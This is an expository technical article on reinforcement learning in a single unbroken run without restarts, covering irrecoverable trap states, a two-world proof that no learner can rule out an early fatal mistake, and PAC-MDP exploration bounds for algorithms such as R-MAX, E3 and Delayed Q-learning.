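# Exploration without restarts in discounted reinforcement learning: irrecoverable states and the limits of learning guarantees

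## Discounted decision problems and learning from one unbroken run

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act well by trial and error. The program, called the learner or the agent, observes its state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It does not know beforehand what its actions will do, so it has to try them, and some will turn out badly. Much of the theory lets the learner start over after a bad attempt. Learning is harder in a single uninterrupted run, because the learner has to continue from wherever its early mistakes have led.

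### States, rewards and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions might be its motor commands, and the reward might be 1 for every step on which it carries a parcel. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, as in most of the theory.

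A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state. A learning algorithm is also a policy in a wider sense, because its choices can depend on everything it has observed so far.

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, lets us summarize an endless stream of rewards as a single number, so that we can compare policies. A reward that arrives i steps from now is multiplied by γ^i, and the value of a policy from state s is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. No state can have a higher value, since no reward exceeds 1. Some authors, including Kakade (2003) in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, multiply every value by 1 − γ, which turns the 100 into 1. Figures from different papers can therefore differ by a large factor and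 still mean the same thing.

Discounting also limits how far ahead an agent needs to look. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, calculated the number of steps after which all later rewards together add at most ε to the value. With rewards of at most 1, this number is (1/(1 − γ)) · log(1/(ε(1 − γ))). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is about 460 steps, and all later rewards add at most 1 to a value that can be as high as 100.

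The optimal value V*(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ], where the sum runs over the next states s′.

In words, the best choice in s is the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. In a state that gives reward 1 and leads back to itself, the equation is V* = 1 + 0.99 · V*, so V* is again 100. Solving the equation when the rewards and transition probabilities are known is called planning. One way is to start from any guess and repeatedly substitute it into the right-hand side, since each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. A learner does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from what it observes.

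V*(s) is defined for every state and does not depend on how the learner reached it. A state from which little reward can be obtained has a low V*, and a learner that achieves that low value is acting optimally from that state on.

### What discounting does not do

Discounting gives later rewards less weight, but it does not move the learner to a different state. By step 460 the remaining rewards hardly matter to the value of the first state, yet the learner must still choose an action in whatever state its earlier actions have led to. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define the learning problem as this loop of observing, acting and moving to the next state, repeated forever.

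The point is easy to miss because γ is also commonly read as the probability that the run continues. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor reflects an assumption that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. If the run continues after each step with probability γ, it reaches step i with probability γ^i, so the expected total of undiscounted rewards up to the end equals the discounted sum. At γ = 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) extends the equivalence to other random lengths by weighting each step by the probability that the run lasts at least that long.

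The two readings use the same discount factor. An ending helps a learner only if a new run from the start follows it. In the setting with uncertain episode lengths, a new run does follow, because the learner plays a series of episodes. In the continuing discounted problem, the ending is only a way of interpreting the weights, and the environment never stops or restarts.

Two algorithms use the same random stopping rule, but only one resets the learner's state. In *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023), Moulin and Neu have the learner take a reset action with probability 1 − γ in each round, which puts it in a state drawn afresh from the initial distribution. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022), Xu, Dong and Van Roy use the same probability to end a "pseudo-episode". The agent then draws a new model of the environment from its current beliefs,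 computes a new policy, and continues from the state it was already in. A given policy has the same discounted value in both settings, but the difference matters if the learner enters a trap, meaning one or more states with low optimal value that no policy can leave. The reset takes Moulin and Neu's learner out after 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99, while a learner that only resamples its model gets a new policy and stays in the trap. Xu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all the states that matter in the long run are reachable from one another.

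If anything, discounting makes early mistakes matter more. When the score is the average reward over a long run, 1,000 poor steps in a run of a million lower it by at most a tenth of a percent, and a learner can make up for what Kearns and Singh call its "youthful mistakes". Under discounting it cannot, because the first few hundred steps carry nearly all the weight. Kearns and Singh therefore require only that, after a reasonable time, the learner has a policy that is near-optimal from its current state. Discounting starts again from that point, but the learner is not returned to an earlier state.

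### How the learner reaches the environment

The guarantees possible for a learning algorithm depend heavily on how it may collect data. Kakade distinguishes three kinds of access to the environment. In the hardest, the online simulation model, the agent follows "one unbroken chain of experience" and can get information only by acting from its current state. The generative model is at the other extreme. It is a simulator that returns a sampled reward and next state for any state and action requested, in any order. The intermediate case allows restarts from a fixed distribution μ. The agent can break off at any time and continue from a state drawn from μ, but it can't choose that state. How much this helps depends on μ. If restarts always return the agent to the same small part of the environment, they give it little help with the rest.

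Much of the theory instead uses the episodic setting, where the learner makes repeated attempts of a fixed length H. Each attempt begins from a start state, regardless of how the previous one went.

Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, describe interaction with an MDP through two commands. RESET sets the current state to an initial state and returns it. NEXT(a) takes action a in the current state, returns a reward and a new state, and makes the new state current. Their continuing learner calls RESET once, at the start, and then calls NEXT for T steps. An episodic learner with H = 100 calls RESET before every 100 calls of NEXT, or 100 times over 10,000 steps. Moulin and Neu's learner, at γ = 0.99, calls RESET about as often, but at random times. A generative model needs a third command, which takes a state as well as an action.

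All these learners can face the same MDP with the same γ and V*, but they differ in which states they can get data from and how often. A continuing learner that leaves a region and cannot return gets no more data on that region.

The single run also causes a statistical difficulty. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, note that any two states or actions on one infinite trajectory depend on each other, whereas episodes provide fresh starts. This dependence complicates the proofs, but better mathematics has largely dealt with it. The learner's inability to return to some states is a separate problem that better proofs cannot remove.

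Online learning in discounted infinite-horizon MDPs is not yet fully solved, according to the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) describes infinite-horizon learning as less developed than episodic learning, with many algorithms needing a long initial period before their guarantees mean much. This gap matters in practice because resets are often unrealistic, as Marin Moreno, Brégère and Gaillard (2026) point out in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints*.

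*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compares simulated robot tasks with and without random resets, which occur with probability 0.001 per step. In two of the tasks, the algorithms did much better with resets. In one of these, where a humanoid figure has to stand up, the agent without resets stayed for long periods in a small region of the state space. The region was not a true trap, since some sequence of actions led out, but the agent explored too weakly to find one. Resets moved the agent out of the region. In the other, a swimming task, the proposed explanation is that resets keep the agent near its initial state, so it has far less of the environment to learn about. Resets can evidently make up for poor exploration even where recovery is possible in principle. The experiments provide less evidence about environments where recovery is impossible.

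### Earning reward and ending with a good policy

A learner can be judged by how much reward it earns while it learns, or only by how good a policy it delivers at the end. Kakade regards the second criterion as sensible when there is offline access to the environment or a learning period in which poor performance is acceptable. He observes that people often care about the total reward in the online setting.

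With restarts, the two goals nearly coincide. If a learner plays 10,000 episodes from the same start state and loses 500 units of reward in total compared with the best policy, its average loss per episode is 0.05. A policy picked at random from the 10,000 it played has the same expected loss from that start state. Moulin and Neu use this conversion to turn a bound on their learner's total loss into a guarantee about the policy it returns. The conversion works because every loss in the sum is measured from the same start state.

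In a single run, each loss refers to the state the learner is in at that step. If the learner visits the start state only once, only one of the 10,000 terms concerns that state, so the total loss can be small even if the policy there is terrible. Moulin and Neu argue that if the process permanently leaves the states around the start, the agent sees the part of the environment relevant to their objective only once and cannot learn a good policy for it from a single stream of experience. They conclude that their reset action is, in general, necessary.

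The right goal depends on whether anyone will start again from the beginning. A manufacturer that lets one robot learn and then ships a thousand copies needs a policy that works from the start, and what happens to the first robot matters little by comparison. A learner that only ever gets one run can't use a good policy for a start state to which it cannot return, because it would have needed that policy before its first step.

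As early research moved away from resets, the goal of learning changed. Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner a reset operation that let it abandon an attempt at any time and start again from the same initial state. He proved that such a learner can find, with high probability, a policy whose value from the initial state is within ε of the best, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ). Strehl and colleagues credit this as the first proof that efficient learning of this kind is possible, and note that later algorithms, including Kearns and Singh's E3 and Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX, achieved polynomial guarantees without resets.

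E3 and R-MAX learn without restarts, but their guarantees differ from Fiechter's. In the discounted case, E3 halts in some state and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from that state, while Fiechter's policy is near-optimal from the starting state. Kakade proved a sharper result for a version of R-MAX, but states explicitly that it too covers only the states the agent happens to visit, from which the agent acts near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

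He and colleagues observe in Remark 4.2 of their paper that, without a generative model, an agent in a discounted MDP may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there, because it has no "restarting" mechanism like the one in episodic MDPs. They conclude that guarantees on regret (the reward lost compared with optimal play) and on the sample complexity of exploration (the number of steps on which the learner's policy is clearly worse than optimal) are both "not sufficient to ensure a good policy being learned". They call this "the fundamental limitation in the online learning of discounted MDPs".

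A learner may still succeed, because the environment may have no bad states or the learner may be lucky enough to miss them. But the remark comes just before a theorem showing that the paper's own method has, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee across all problems of a given size. A learner can therefore be about as good as possible by the accepted measure and still have no assurance of a good policy. This leaves open whether a cleverer learner could avoid the bad states and, if none can, what one would have to add to the problem to get a stronger guarantee.

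## Why no learner can rule out an early irrecoverable mistake

Even a cleverer learner could not, in general, avoid the bad states and still find the good ones, as an example with one decision proves.

### Two worlds that look the same

A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 starts in a safe state with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in the safe state. "Go" gives a reward of 0 and takes it to a second state, which it can never leave. The second state gives a reward of 0 at every step in world A and 1 at every step in world B. The learner knows what "stay" does but has never tried "go", and it does not know which world it is in.

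Staying forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 in both worlds. Going at once is worth 0 in world A and 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99 in world B, because the rewards of 1 in B begin one step later. The best policy is to stay forever in A and to go immediately in B. The second state is permanent in both worlds, but it is a trap only in A, since a learner in B has no reason to leave.

Until the learner first tries "go", it sees the safe state and a reward of 0.9 at every step in both worlds. A learning algorithm can base its choices only on what it has observed and perhaps on random numbers. So at each step, if it has always stayed so far, its probability of going is the same in A and B. Let τ be the number of steps it stays before it first goes, with τ = ∞ if it never goes. Then τ has the same probability distribution in both worlds.

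In world A, the learner collects 0.9 for τ steps and nothing afterwards, which is worth 90 · (1 − γ^τ). Compared with staying forever, it loses 90 · γ^τ. In world B, it collects the same rewards at first, and then a continuation worth 99, discounted by γ^τ. The total is 90 + 9 · γ^τ, which is 9 · (1 − γ^τ) less than the best possible 99. Write x for the expected value E[γ^τ], which is 1 for a learner that goes at once and 0 for one that never goes. Then:

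- expected loss in A = 90x
- expected loss in B = 9(1 − x)

The two losses are equal at x = 1/11, where each is 90/11 (about 8.2). A larger x increases the loss in A and a smaller x increases the loss in B, so every learner loses at least 90/11 in one of the two worlds.

| Learner | Expected loss in A | Expected loss in B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes at once | 90 | 0 |
| Goes with probability 1% at each step | 45.2 | 4.5 |
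| Stays for 239 steps, then goes | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Goes at once with probability 1/11, otherwise never | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Never goes | 0 | 9 |

The learner that waits 239 steps does about as well as any learner can by this standard, yet in world A it is certain to enter the trap. Its loss is small only because discounting from the first step gives little weight to anything that happens so late. The learner that never goes has a worst case of 9, which is close to the minimum, but it gets that result by never learning what "go" does.

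Without discounting, the loss grows with the length of the run. Suppose the run lasts T steps and the learner stays for m of them, on average, before it first goes. In world A it loses 0.9 on each remaining step, or 0.9(T − m) in total. In world B it loses 0.1 on each step it stays, or 0.1m in total, give or take one unit for the unpaid "go" step. The two losses are equal at m = 0.9T, so the larger is always at least about 0.09T, which is 900 units over 10,000 steps and 90,000 over a million. No algorithm can therefore guarantee the sublinear regret that researchers usually want, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

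Allowing a small probability of failure does not help much. If a learner in world A has at most a 1% chance of ever going in, the same learner in world B also has at most a 1% chance, so it misses the better state there at least 99% of the time.

### Why a better algorithm does not help

The proof covers every possible distribution of τ, so it applies to every algorithm, including one with unlimited computing power. The learner lacks an observation that it can get within a single run only by taking the action.

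A learner that knew everything about the environment except which action is right could not rule out the mistake either. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, give an example they call "Heaven and hell", in which one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. If each action is equally likely to be the right one, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2 over T steps.

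Some analyses, including that of He and colleagues, assume that the learner knows the reward of every action in every state beforehand. The argument still holds under this assumption if both worlds contain both permanent states and differ only in which one "go" leads to. The learner then knows that one state gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, but not which one "go" leads to.

The problem is hard because the learner cannot undo the action. If "go" in world A gave a reward of 0 and then returned the learner to the safe state, the learner would lose 0.9 by trying it once and would then know, for the rest of the run, what "go" does.

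### "Heaven or Hell"

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call one version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which is which. Any unexplored action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can't safely ignore it or try it.

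In the example with "stay" and "go", a learner that has the information that "stay" is safe can always choose it and lose no more than 9. "Heaven or Hell" is harsher because the agent must take one of two actions, neither of which is known to be safe, so even a learner designed only to avoid disaster has no guarantee of avoiding it.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the argument with two environments. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, while action b leads permanently to a state with a reward of 0. The second environment swaps the two actions. Every algorithm has linear regret (a loss proportional to the length of the run) in at least one of them. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair, taken from Marcus Hutter, to show that no algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in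 the general reinforcement learning problem. An early version appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which concludes: "No single system can perform well in both environments".

### How ordinary exploration enters the trap

The proof leaves learners free to choose where to take their losses. Most exploration methods choose to take them in world A.

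Optimism means giving poorly known actions the highest value they could plausibly have. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced R-MAX, which starts with a model in which every action in every state returns the maximum reward. UCBVI-γ, the method of He and colleagues, starts every action at a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. "Go" keeps this value until the learner tries it. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to a state worth at most 100, so a learner that knows what "stay" does values it at no more than 0.9 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.9. "Go" looks better by at least 0.1, so the learner chooses it. It would do the same if "stay" gave any other reward below 1.

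The learner may choose "stay" for many steps before it tries "go", because UCBVI-γ adds an uncertainty bonus to its estimates, which can keep the estimate for "stay" at 100. But this bonus shrinks each time the learner stays, while the estimate for "go" does not change. Once in the trap, the learner finds that every reward there is 0 and lowers its estimates. Every policy has value 0 there, so the learner counts as acting optimally from then on.

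In world B, the same rule leads the learner to the best state. Optimism is sensible when a wrong guess wastes only a few steps and teaches the learner something. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) traces this to the assumption of ergodicity, which it describes as some policy eventually leading from any state to any other. Under that assumption, an algorithm can explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited. The paper argues that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much.

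Random exploration has the same result. If the learner tries "go" with probability 1% at each step, its chance of still being in the safe state after t steps is 0.99^t, which is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) write the general survival probability as the product of the survival probabilities at each step. This product tends to zero whenever the risk per step stays above some fixed positive minimum.

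Exploring less and less over time may not be enough. If the probability of trying "go" at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of surviving T steps is exactly 1/(T + 1), which tends to zero. If the probability is instead 1/(t + 1)², half of all learners never try "go". These learners survive in world A but never find the better state in world B. Kosoy observes that algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter if they are designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments and regret is defined to exclude the losses from earlier mistakes.

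Shaik and Venkataraman tested this in simulated robot tasks where they could adjust how much of the environment was irrecoverable. In one task, a robot arm moved objects on a table and could not retrieve any that fell off. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with resets. Part of this gap is built into the comparison, because a reset undoes a fall. A more informative comparison is with a version of the task that had a shelf within the arm's reach to catch the objects. Objects fell off the table just as often, but no run ended in an irrecoverable state.

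One planning method did better in a navigation task with a region that captured slow-moving agents. The agent learned to cross the region fast enough to escape, and it was never caught when following its final policy. But it was caught while exploring, and a learner with only one run might never have been able to use that policy.

### Asking for less

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that it is dangerous even to require only that a learner do as well as possible from wherever it ends up, if it must do so in every computable environment. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current situation.

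Their proof also compares two worlds. Suppose an agent has tried some action nine times, with poor results, and never tries it again. A second world behaves identically up to that point but pays the maximum reward forever after the tenth try. The agent cannot tell the two apart. In the second world it is always one action away from the maximum value, so it never becomes optimal. An agent with the guarantee therefore can't stop after nine tries, or any other number, as long as opportunities keep coming. The same holds for any computable plan of several steps. The theorem assumes that the world the agent is actually in does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found them could stop looking.

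Suppose that one of these plans has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The probability that the agent survives n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. So the agent is eventually destroyed, unless it stops having opportunities to destroy itself, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it "incapacitated". One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and because he never tried, he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

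The theorem applies only to learners with this guarantee, and not every learner needs it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward given its prior beliefs about the world. AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and it is not asymptotically optimal.

### What could break the symmetry

A stronger guarantee needs something that separates world A from world B, or that makes it cheap to find out which one is real. Plaut and colleagues sort the options into assuming that all errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and giving it outside help. In the example, they would work roughly as follows:

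- **Restarts.** If the learner returns to the safe state every 100 steps, trying "go" at the start of one attempt costs 90 units of undiscounted reward in world A. It can then stay in every later attempt.
- **Recoverability.** If the bad state had an exit that took ten steps, the learner would lose about ten units by trying "go".
- **A simulator.** Two queries are enough. The first returns the state that "go" leads to, and the second returns the reward there. The learner itself never leaves the safe state.
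- **Prior knowledge.** If world A has probability p, going is worth 99(1 − p) on average and staying is worth 90. The learner should go only if p is below 1/11.
- **Help.** A mentor who knows which world it is can tell the learner what to do.

The first two change how much the learner loses from its mistakes, while the other three give it information that it could not safely collect itself. Prior knowledge is only as reliable as its source. A learner that sets p to 1% when the real world is A will go and lose 90. Leike shows that a bad prior can also keep a Bayesian agent from exploring at all.

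Another approach changes how the agent is scored and leaves the environment as it is. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* suggests counting the wrong choice between heaven and hell as one error rather than as the loss of all later reward, on the grounds that an agent with too little information to choose well doesn't deserve much blame. Plaut and colleagues regard this scoring as a less obvious way of assuming that errors are recoverable, because it counts an agent that has entered hell as successful.

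## Counting mistakes from the states the learner reaches

At every step, a widely used measure of exploration compares the reward the learner will collect from then on with the most it could still collect from its current state.

Counting mistakes from the states the learner reaches is reasonable because no learner can rule out an early irrecoverable mistake. A score that keeps penalizing the learner for that mistake partly measures luck. Counting from the reached states instead measures how well the learner acts from where it is, which is all it can still control once it is in a trap.

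The measure also requires no restarts, no simulator, and no assumption about which states lead to which. Strehl and colleagues point out that their bounds do not depend on how long it takes to travel between states, which may be hard to determine beforehand. Kearns and Singh found that their result for discounted rewards holds in every MDP without modification. For average rewards, they had to weaken the goal because a policy's long-run average reward can depend on the starting state.

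A score based only on the start state can also leave out most of a long run. *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a start state that is left so rarely that the learner will probably still be there after T steps. A guarantee about those T steps, or about the start state's value, implies almost nothing about how many mistakes the learner will make in the rest of the environment.

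### What counts as a mistake

Kakade called this measure the sample complexity of exploration. Write V^A(s_t) for the value of the learner's own continuation at step t, which is the discounted reward it can expect from its current state s_t if it keeps running its algorithm. This includes the effect of anything it will learn later. Step t is a mistake if

V^A(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of such steps in the whole infinite run. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 allows the learner to fall short by one percent of the maximum value.

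Because the definition uses the learner's continuation, a step can be a mistake even if its action is correct, as long as the learner will soon take an action that loses enough value. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, mention an alternative that counts only steps whose own action loses more than ε, assuming optimal play afterwards. Any bound on Kakade's count also applies to this alternative count.

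An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its number of mistakes is below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). This must hold in every MDP and for every choice of ε and δ. Strehl and colleagues call the algorithm efficient if its memory and its computation per step are polynomial too.

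They adopted this criterion because a more ambitious alternative is tractable only in very special cases. That alternative is to compute the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, given a prior over possible environments.

### How R-MAX explores

R-MAX, the optimistic algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz, is the standard example. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, it works as follows:

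1. The learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state. A state-action pair is "unknown" until this count reaches a threshold m, and "known" from then on.
2. It builds a model of the environment. For a known pair, the model uses the average reward and the frequencies of the next states over the first m tries. For an unknown pair, it assumes the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ).
3. It solves the Bellman equation for this model and always takes the action with the highest value.
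4. When another pair becomes known, it updates the model and solves the equation again.

The proof that R-MAX is PAC-MDP concerns the next H steps from the learner's current state, where H is the number of steps after which later rewards hardly matter (about 460 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1). If m is large enough for the model to be accurate on all known pairs, the argument depends on how likely the learner is to try an unknown pair within those steps.

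If the probability is below ε(1 − γ)/2, or 0.5% here, the learner will almost certainly earn about what its model predicts. The model overestimates unknown pairs, so its prediction is at least V*, apart from small errors. The learner's continuation must therefore be near-optimal.

If the probability is 0.5% or more, the step may be a mistake, but the learner has a reasonable chance of soon learning something. The number of such steps is limited because each of the SA pairs is unknown for at most m tries, so the learner tries unknown pairs at most SA · m times in the whole run. In the worst case, each of these tries takes about 200 stretches of 460 steps, or 92,000 steps.

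The general bound is the product of the same quantities. R-MAX needs m to be about S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), H is about 1/(1 − γ), and the number of stretches per try is about 1/(ε(1 − γ)). The number of mistakes is therefore at most S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies this argument to problems where rewards depend on the learner's history. Its proof counts each escape from the known part of the model against the first unknown component the learner reaches, and only a limited number of escapes can count against each component.

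The proof doesn't require the learner to return to any state. If the learner can't reach an unknown pair from its current state, it has zero probability of trying one, so its continuation is near-optimal. In the example with "stay" and "go", "go" becomes known only after m tries, but the learner can take it only once. It stays unknown for the rest of the run but doesn't add to the count, because the learner never returns to the safe state.

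Szita and Szepesvári noticed that earlier versions of a key lemma overlooked the possibility that the learner never collects all m samples of a state-action pair. They repaired the lemma by using the true transition probabilities to fill in the missing samples, only in the proof.

Strehl and colleagues also let R-MAX use prior knowledge by starting an unknown pair at a value below 1/(1 − γ), provided it is not below the pair's true optimal value. If "go" started at 50, R-MAX would never go, because it gets 90 from staying. A starting value of 50 is valid in world A, where "go" is worth 0, but not in world B, where "go" is worth 99, so choosing it safely requires knowing which world the learner is in.

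### E3 and Delayed Q-learning

E3, the earlier algorithm of Kearns and Singh, separates exploration from exploitation. In a state it does not yet know well, it takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it uses only its model of the known states to compute two plans, one to maximize reward and one to reach an unknown state.

Kearns and Singh's "Explore or Exploit Lemma" guarantees that at least one of these plans is good. If the best policy earns much more than any policy that stays among the known states, it must earn the difference elsewhere. It therefore has a substantial chance of leaving the known states within the horizon, and the learner can find a plan that also has a substantial chance of leaving them in that time.

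In the discounted case, E3 halts once the reward plan is within ε of optimal from its current state. In world A, if E3 starts with no information, it enters the trap by its second step because it tries the two actions in turn. It then collects data there until it can model that state accurately, and halts with a policy worth 0. V* is also 0 in the trap, so this outcome satisfies the theorem. R-MAX never halts, and its guarantee covers the whole run.

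Delayed Q-learning, from 2006, stores a value for each state-action pair instead of building a model. Each value starts at the maximum. After trying a pair m times, the algorithm averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state over those tries and adds a small bonus. It replaces the stored value with the result only if doing so lowers the value by at least a fixed amount. Values can't fall below zero, so the total number of updates is limited. The proof counts these updates where the R-MAX proof counts newly known pairs.

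### How many mistakes

Strehl and colleagues compared the bounds for R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning in 2009. The bound for Delayed Q-learning grows more slowly with the number of states, while the bound for R-MAX grows more slowly as ε shrinks and γ approaches 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, R-MAX has the lower bound at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 if there are fewer than about 10,000 states.

Szita and Szepesvári removed the extra factor of S from R-MAX with a modified version, MoRmax. R-MAX collects enough data to estimate every transition probability of a state-action pair accurately, which takes a number of samples roughly proportional to S. MoRmax uses batches whose size grows only logarithmically with S. It keeps collecting new batches and revises the model only when the estimated values have fallen enough to justify the change.

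In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) proved that every algorithm makes at least about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) mistakes in some environment. They also gave an algorithm that matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but only if each action can lead to at most two next states and the learner knows those states beforehand. They call this assumption "unfortunate" and probably unnecessary. Without it, their upper bound has an extra factor of S.

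Their hard environment contains no trap. The learner spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps in a waiting state and then chooses an action. One action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state, where the learner earns 1 per step for a while, instead of a bad state, where it earns nothing. Either way, it eventually returns to the waiting state. Finding the best action takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) choices per action. The last factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the waiting state, where the learner can do nothing wrong, but where most steps still count as mistakes if it is going to choose badly afterwards.

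Dong and colleagues then improved the results for algorithms that, like Delayed Q-learning, do not store a model. They also built an environment in which Delayed Q-learning makes on the order of 1/ε³ mistakes, so its weak bound comes partly from the algorithm, not only from the proof. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020) improved the results further in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with two algorithms, one of which matches the lower bound when ε is small enough.

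As of 2026, the strongest general bound appears to be the one in *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025). When their learner has little data on a state-action pair, it gives less weight to the estimated reward and more to a measure of its own uncertainty. The bound has two terms, and the first equals the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The second is no larger than the first when ε is at most 1/(S(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this condition holds for up to 100 states. Ma and Lee describe theirs as the first online algorithm to come this close to the lower bound without a generative model, although Zhang and colleagues had already done so for sufficiently small ε.

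| Method | Year | Mistakes, up to constants and logarithms | With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | 2002 | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 10¹² · S²A |
| Delayed Q-learning | 2006 | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 10¹⁶ · SA |
| MoRmax | 2010 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 10¹² · SA |
| Lattimore and Hutter, two next states | 2012 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10⁶ · SA |
| Lattimore and Hutter, general | 2012 | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10⁶ · S²A |
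| Dong and colleagues | 2019 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁷) | 10¹⁴ · SA |
| Zhang and colleagues, any ε | 2020 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)^5.5) | 10¹¹ · SA |
| Zhang and colleagues, small ε | 2020 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | needs a smaller ε |
| Ma and Lee | 2025 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1−γ)²) | 10⁶ · SA + 10⁴ · S²A |
| Lower bound for every algorithm | 2012 | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10⁶ · SA |

By these figures, the earlier bound of Zhang and colleagues is lower than Ma and Lee's only when there are more than about ten million states. All the upper bounds are worst-case bounds, which Strehl and colleagues warn can be far too pessimistic for environments found in practice.

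### Scoring worlds A and B

Suppose the learner in world A will stay for k more steps and then go. Its continuation is worth 90 · (1 − 0.99^k), which is 90 · 0.99^k less than the best possible value of 90. This shortfall is more than 1 for every k from 0 to 447. However long the learner waits, at most 448 steps therefore count as mistakes, namely the step on which it goes and up to 447 before it. Any earlier steps are near-optimal because discounting reduces the loss from going to less than 1. Once the learner is in the trap, V* is 0 and every later step is optimal.

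In world B, the same learner's mistake is to wait too long. It falls short by 9 · (1 − 0.99^k), which is more than 1 when k is at least 12. Learners that decide at random are scored before they make their choice.

| Learner | Mistakes in A (ε = 1) | Mistakes in B (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes at once | 1 | 0 |
| Stays for 239 steps, then goes | 240 | 228 |
| Stays for 1,000 steps, then goes | 448 | 989 |
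| Goes with probability 1% at each step | 100 on average | 100 on average |
| Goes with probability 0.01% at each step | 0 | 10,000 on average |
| Never goes | 0 | infinitely many |

The learner that goes immediately does very well in this table. It makes only one mistake in A and loses 90 by it, the largest loss possible there, but the count would be the same if it had lost 1.1. R-MAX behaves like this learner if it already knows what "stay" does.

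The learner that goes with probability 0.01% never makes a mistake, because its expected loss at each step in A is about 0.9, just below the tolerance. Yet it is certain to enter the trap eventually, after 10,000 steps on average.

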